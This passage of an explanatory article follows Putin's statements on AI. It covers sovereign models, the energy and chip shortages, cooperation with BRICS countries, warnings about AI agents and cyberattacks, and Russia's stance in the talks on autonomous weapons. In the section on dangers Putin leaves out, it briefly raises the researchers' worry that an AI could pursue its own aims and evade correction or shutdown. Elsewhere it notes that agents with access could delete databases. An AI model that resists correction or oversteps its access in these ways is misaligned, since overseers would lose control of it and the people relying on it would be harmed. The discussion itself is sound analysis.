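- give users of every mobile operating system a choice of AI models and agents
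- create conditions for faster adoption, so that investment in the models pays
- use AI more widely in science and in national technology projects

The proposal to let people choose the model on their phones is the most interesting of these because it relies on competition. Putin said citizens should be able to pick a model, "including a domestic one", as ПРАЙМ quoted him, rather than have to use the one system that comes with the phone. Russia has already tried this with search engines. After a 2017 settlement with the country's competition authority, Google had to offer Russian Android users a choice of search engine, and by the end of 2018 Yandex handled more than half of Android searches in Russia. A good local product can win under such a scheme, but the scheme is also hard to reconcile with the fear of foreign influence, since a real choice would leave foreign models on the list.

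Putin also connected AI with jobs. According to headlines in Ведомости, he said that AI could help the country overcome its limited population and that everyone would have to learn to work with it. ПРАЙМ listed the replacement of mid-level staff among his themes. Presidents in many countries would avoid that last subject, but Russian unemployment was close to 2 per cent in 2025 and the war has taken hundreds of thousands of men out of the workforce. Employers therefore have more reason to want automation than to fear it. Automation is still unlikely to match the shortages, because language models do office work and the workers lost to the army and the arms factories are mostly drivers, welders and builders.

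### Electricity without chips

Energy took up a large part of both speeches. In 2025 Putin said that Russia would build 38 nuclear power units in less than two decades, mainly in the Urals, Siberia and the Far East, with almost the same total capacity as its existing nuclear plants. He wanted data centres beside the largest plants, mass production of small nuclear plants, and modern coal generation. In 2026 he called the shortage of power a "bottleneck" for AI, according to *Путин назвал дефицит электроэнергии "бутылочным горлышком" в развитии ИИ* (2026) from the city news site Москва 24. He also asked for large and small nuclear plants and a better grid, according to *Путин поручил развивать крупные и малые АЭС для технологий ИИ* (2026) in the business daily Kommersant.

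Nuclear engineering is one of the few parts of the chain in which Russia is a world leader. Its floating plant, the *Akademik Lomonosov*, has supplied power to the Arctic port of Pevek since 2019, but it produces only 70 megawatts. The largest American data centres for AI need about a gigawatt, the output of about fourteen such plants. The building programme calls for thirty-eight units in under twenty years, or about two a year, which is roughly double the rate at which Russia connected them in the 2010s. Most of the new capacity would arrive well after 2030.

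One of Putin's arguments for small power plants is mistaken. He said that data has to reach its users within fractions of a second, so the data centre and its power source should be close to them. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a signal from Moscow to a data centre 5,000 kilometres away in Siberia and back would take around 50 milliseconds. A chatbot takes far longer than that to write a sentence. Being close to users matters for driverless vehicles and factory controls, but it makes no difference to training a model and hardly any to using one.

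Russia is shorter of AI chips than of electricity, and more power can't make up for missing chips. The largest AI computer Russia has entered in the Top500, the international ranking of supercomputers, is Yandex's Chervonenkis, which dates from 2021 and has 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2024 the American company xAI put 100,000 of the newer H100 chips in one building. Russian firms have bought more hardware since and no longer advertise it, so the true gap is uncertain, but no plausible amount of smuggling could close it.

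The gap in money is just as wide. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about 400 billion dollars on capital investment in 2025, much of it for AI. The whole Russian federal budget that year was a little over 500 billion. Putin's answer in 2026 was public-private partnership, which, according to Ведомости, should get data centres built faster. Москва 24 reported him as saying that the technology needs huge investment and that its long-term commercial success is not guaranteed. With the central bank's key rate at 16 per cent at the end of 2025, private investors would want the state to carry much of that risk.

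Model performance is harder to compare, because Russian models rarely appear in international tests. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said in March 2026 that Yandex's Alice had already surpassed foreign services, according to Business Magazine's *Russia Ready to Share AI Experience and Technologies, Says Prime Minister Mishustin* (2026). That may be true of some everyday tasks in Russian, but outside assessments are much lower. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and none from Russia, and the British firm Tortoise Media's Global AI Index ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries that year. Counts of "notable" models are biased towards those that English-speaking researchers have heard of, but these researchers would have noticed a frontier model from Moscow.

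### Readings abroad

Foreign reporters mostly presented Putin's premises alongside Russia's means, without disputing them. Bryanski, reporting for Reuters, mentioned Russia's lag behind the United States and China alongside the call for sovereignty. Euronews' *Putin welcomed by dancing robot* (2025) led with the robot and the reactors, and World Nuclear News' *Nuclear energy can power Russia's AI, says Putin* treated the speech as news for the power industry. Meduza's headline on the commission singled out the FSB chief, the defence minister and Putin's former bodyguard. Their membership is a fair reason to think that "sovereign" will mean control at home as well as independence abroad, although the commission has more economic officials than security ones.

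Sovereign AI also has respected supporters outside Russia. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told a conference in Dubai in February 2024 that every country needed to own the production of its own intelligence, because AI codifies a society's culture and history. Putin's argument is nearly the same, though Huang has a commercial interest in making it because Nvidia sells AI chips. France, India and the United Arab Emirates have all backed national models, but most of them openly buy foreign hardware and settle for controlling the parts that matter most to them. It would be more realistic for Russia, too, to build a few models of its own for the state and the army and let everyone else use whatever works best.

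### Partners for a sovereign system

Putin has never proposed that Russia develop sovereign AI alone. According to the Kremlin transcript, on 11 December 2024 he announced an international alliance of national AI associations and development institutions from the BRICS countries (a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) and other interested states. Governments did not sign anything, so the alliance can arrange joint research but cannot commit a country to share chips or money. In the same speech, he promised technical help to countries of the "Global South and East" and offered to develop models in their languages.

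China matters more than the rest of the alliance combined. Around New Year 2025 the Kremlin published Putin's order that the government and Sber develop cooperation with China in AI research. China has the strongest open-weight models and the only large chip industry outside the reach of Western sanctions, but it needs most of those chips itself. By Putin's reasoning, if Russia trains on Chinese weights and waits for Chinese processors, it has exchanged one foreign supplier for another. China is friendlier to Moscow than the United States is, but that could change, since Putin was still calling companies like Microsoft and Siemens partners in 2021.

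Russia is also offering to be a supplier. A week before the 2026 conference, Putin called Russia a good partner for countries that want to develop AI, Kommersant reported. In 2025 he had offered them small nuclear plants for data centres, according to TASS's *Russia plans to transition to mass production of small nuclear power plants*. His argument against depending on foreign suppliers also applies to these countries, since a Russian supplier could cut them off too.

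Putin offers to help other countries build sovereign models rather than sell them finished ones. At the Eurasian Economic Forum in Astana in May 2026, he proposed a high-level international meeting on AI in Russia in 2027 to discuss cooperation on sovereign models, linked computing and energy infrastructure, and adapting AI to local needs. In December 2024 he had suggested a similar meeting. Kazakhstan, the forum's host, already had a national language model, KazLLM, which was released that same month. Its developers built it on Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta.

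## Warnings of danger, opposition to bans and calls for international rules

In arguing for sovereign AI, Putin treats foreign ownership of models as the main danger. Since 2023 he has also spoken about dangers that would remain even if Russia used only its own models. He thinks banning AI is pointless but has called for international rules on it.

### Gunpowder and the bomb

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Musk signed it. Putin opposed a ban that year, saying it would only move development elsewhere.

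For Russia, this is a good argument. The country trains none of the leading models, so a Russian ban would hardly have slowed the field. The argument is weaker for the United States, which had most of the leading laboratories in 2023 and, with its allies, controlled the supply of advanced chips, so a pause there would have slowed everyone for a while.

At Putin's annual televised question session that December, a student appeared on screen with an AI-generated version of Putin's face and voice and asked about the risks of neural networks. Putin replied that only one person should look like him and speak with his voice, and that person would be Putin himself.

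He gave a fuller answer in February 2024, when the American commentator Tucker Carlson interviewed him in the Kremlin and asked when the "AI empire" would begin. According to the Kremlin's transcript, Putin first talked about genetically engineered soldiers and Musk's brain implants. He then said that nobody can stop research in AI or genetics today, just as nobody could once stop gunpowder. But he said the nuclear powers began to reach agreements when they realised that careless use of their weapons could drive humanity to extinction. In his view, the time for an international agreement will come once people see a threat in the "unbridled and uncontrolled development of AI, or genetics, or any other fields".

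The nuclear comparison is less reassuring than Putin made it sound. The first treaty limiting nuclear tests came in 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima and only after the Cuban missile crisis. The first limits on American and Soviet missile numbers came in 1972, and they were easier to check because satellites could count missile silos. A trained AI model is a file that anyone can copy. Inspectors could probably find the huge data centres that train the largest models, but would struggle to check what people do with a model afterwards.

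Putin was also an awkward advocate for this precedent. A year before the interview he had suspended Russia's participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. In November 2023 he withdrew Russia's ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests.

### "Digital totalitarianism"

On 1 October 2026 Putin told the Valdai Discussion Club, a Russian foreign-policy forum, that the world needed to work out rules for using AI in good time, RIA Novosti reported. This position is more cautious than the one he took in 2024, when he told Carlson that an agreement would come after people felt threatened.

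In the same speech he called "digital totalitarianism" inhuman, gloomy and a dead end, according to Москва 24. *Тупиковый, мрачный и антигуманный* (2026), from the Russian information security news site SecurityLab, links the phrase to his call to consider the social consequences of AI.

Putin may have had companies in mind when he spoke of "digital totalitarianism". At the World Economic Forum's online meeting in January 2021, he complained that technology giants were competing with states and trying to control society as they saw fit. But most people would take the term to mean a state that uses machines to watch its citizens, and Russia has done some of that. In August 2019, Nikolai Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted activist. Police traced him, apparently with facial recognition, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court then fined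 him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. By then Russia had left the Council of Europe, to which the court belongs.

### The "black October" of 2026

Putin gave his most detailed warning at AI Journey on 26 November 2026. According to RIA Novosti, he said AI had reached a qualitatively different level of autonomy because of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little human direction. He said agents make AI a stronger tool for both creating things and doing harm, because it multiplies people's errors and malice along with their abilities. Vesti's *Путин: наблюдается рост инцидентов с использованием ИИ* (2026), a report on the website of a state news channel, adds that an AI's access to data, systems and resources can create further threats.

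This is a fair description of the problem. An agent with a company's passwords can do more damage by mistake than a chatbot can, such as deleting a database rather than producing a wrong sentence.

Putin's example was October 2026, which he said specialists call a "black October" because of a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks. *Путин предупредил о способности ИИ усиливать ошибки и злой умысел людей* (2026) reports that one of those specialists, his digital minister Maksut Shadayev, had already used the phrase for attacks on Russian information systems. The article was published by Life.ru, a news site that Shadayev's ministry helps to fund. Shadayev explained that neural networks had made it much easier to find vulnerabilities in software. That is plausible, and it also helps defenders if they find and repair the vulnerabilities first.

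Putin also said that the number of incidents involving AI was multiplying worldwide. Stanford's AI Index, which uses a public database of incidents, counted 233 in 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before. The count grew fast but did not double, and part of the increase probably reflects closer attention from journalists. Putin may have meant a longer period, or only cyberattacks.

Москва 24 reported that Putin wanted to define powers that AI agents must not exercise without a human. Ведомости reported that he called for protecting critical infrastructure, citizens and businesses from AI incidents.

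Limits on agents are sensible but hard to put into practice. A bank can let an agent prepare a payment and require an employee to approve it, but an employee who has to approve a thousand payments a day will soon stop reading them. The limits also conflict with Putin's hope that AI will make up for Russia's shortage of workers, because much of the labor an agent saves comes from not having a person check each step.

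Putin said very little about war in the warning. Vesti and Life.ru both mention harm in the military sphere, but the direct quotation in Inforos's *Путин: ИИ может послужить мощным инструментом для нанесения военного ущерба* (2026), which this small news agency took from TASS, mentions only "security", although the headline is about military damage. Putin added that Russia must not let anyone, itself included, use the technology against Russia's interests. He did not mention harm that Russia might do to others with AI. However, the main topic of the April meeting at which he had asked for sovereign products was linking AI with national defence, according to www1.ru.

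### Which dangers he leaves out

Putin has named foreign control, misuse by criminals and enemies, human error, cyberattacks and surveillance as dangers of AI. At AI Journey 2025 he also warned against excessive use of AI, for example in education, according to TASS's *Putin does not use AI in his daily routine*. His spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the next day that the president did not use AI in his work.

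Many AI researchers worry instead that a system could pursue its own aims and that people could no longer correct it or switch it off. Putin came closest to raising this concern in September 2017, three weeks after the lesson in Yaroslavl, when he visited Yandex and asked its head, Arkady Volozh, when AI would "eat us". Volozh said he hoped it never would, and pointed out that excavators dig better than people with shovels and have not eaten anyone. Putin answered that excavators don't think. He was joking, but his reply was better than Volozh's because an excavator cannot make plans to evade its driver's control.

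He has not developed the idea since. The "uncontrolled development" he mentioned to Carlson most likely means research without rules, though it could also refer to the researchers' fear. In 2026 he called AI a tool in human hands even as he described its growing autonomy. The human control over agents that he demands would help against a system with aims of its own, but only if people remain able to exercise it.

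Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, saw the development of AI as a sign that the apocalypse was approaching, according to a headline at РБК.

### No ban at home, rules abroad

Putin's opposition to national bans is compatible with his stated support for an international agreement. If one country bans a technology, the work moves to another, so someone who opposes bans for that reason should favour a limit accepted by all the countries that matter.

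In 2026, however, he gave a stronger reason for opposing bans. He asked Russia not to introduce "excessive" bans or try to block technologies because, as Life.ru quoted him, this was "obviously, simply impossible to do". If so, a treaty cannot block AI either, which leaves room only for rules about how people use it. He also asked for such rules at Valdai. His position is consistent as long as the international rules do not restrict research and development.

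Rules on the use of AI would come too late to prevent some dangers. Developers could train a model that helps people make biological weapons, and someone could steal it before release. The nuclear treaties Putin admires applied before weapons were used, by limiting testing and the number of weapons.

If Putin rejects limits on Russia because other countries would not follow them, his government should be among the keenest to negotiate common limits. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, are the best test of this because the United Nations has discussed them for more than a decade.

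### Russia in the talks on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, five days before Putin's speech, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules.

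The Geneva talks work by consensus, so Russia could have blocked the decision but let it pass. That counts in its favour, though agreeing to two years of talks was a small concession. Its voting record in the UN General Assembly, where it has no veto, is clearer. In December 2023, 152 countries voted for a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus, India and Mali voted against it. A year later, only Russia and North Korea opposed another non-binding resolution, on military uses of AI in general.

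Russian diplomats have given several reasons over the years, and their critics, mainly the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Stop Killer Robots campaign, have answered most of them:

| Russia's reason | Critics' reply |
|---|---|
| International humanitarian law already covers these weapons. | That law relies on a person to judge whether an attack is proportionate, and it is unclear who answers for a machine's choice. |
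| States have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. | The ICRC has a working definition, and negotiators can settle the wording while they draft. |
| Autonomous weapons may make fewer errors than human operators and spare civilians. | Accuracy in tests says little about a battlefield with smoke, jamming and people trying to surrender. |
| Debates elsewhere undermine the expert talks in Geneva. | Consensus in Geneva lets a single country hold up everyone else. |

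Russia's third reason should be taken more seriously than it usually is, because tired and frightened soldiers do make terrible mistakes. But it is an argument for allowing weapons that are demonstrably better than soldiers, and a binding treaty could allow those while banning the rest. The ICRC proposes roughly this, with a prohibition on unpredictable systems and those that target people, and restrictions on the others.

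Russia also accepts in principle that humans should control weapons, but it wants each state to decide what that control means. Putin is stricter about office software, where he wants rules on what AI agents may do without a human, even though his diplomats resist binding rules on autonomous weapons.

The war in Ukraine probably explains Russia's opposition to bans better than any legal argument. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can find its target alone for the last stretch of its flight is very useful to both sides. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian strike drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself using an onboard computer from the American company Nvidia. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, but Ukraine is developing similar systems, and Russia very likely is too. In 2017 Putin forecast that wars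 would be fought with drones, and his government has little wish to limit them while it is using them in a war.

### The state of Russian law

At home, Russia has mostly regulated AI through exemptions and advice. A 2020 federal law lets companies test new technologies, including driverless vehicles, under temporary exemptions from normal rules. Sber, Yandex and other companies signed a voluntary code of ethics in 2021. Russia has no law in force like the European Union's AI Act, which sets duties based on a system's risk.

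In early October 2026, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said most companies would remain free to choose their AI systems, but the government would decide when critical sectors must use national or sovereign models. According to Life.ru, these stricter rules should take effect on 1 March 2027.

For the sectors concerned, this amounts to a ban on foreign models. Putin could defend the ban as limited rather than "excessive", and protecting power stations from a foreign supplier is a reasonable aim. But the rule deals with only one of the dangers on his list. A Russian model can also make mistakes, and attackers can trick a Russian agent as easily as a foreign one. The rule would not have prevented the "black October" either, because it does not control which models attackers use.

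Other parts of the law are still missing. On 27 November, the day after Putin's speech, Ведомости ran headlines about businesses asking the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, to speed up a bill on autonomous transport, and about an economy ministry proposal for rules on deals made by AI agents. The ministry's proposal is closer to what Putin had asked for, because a rule on who is bound by an agent's purchase would force companies to decide what an agent may buy.
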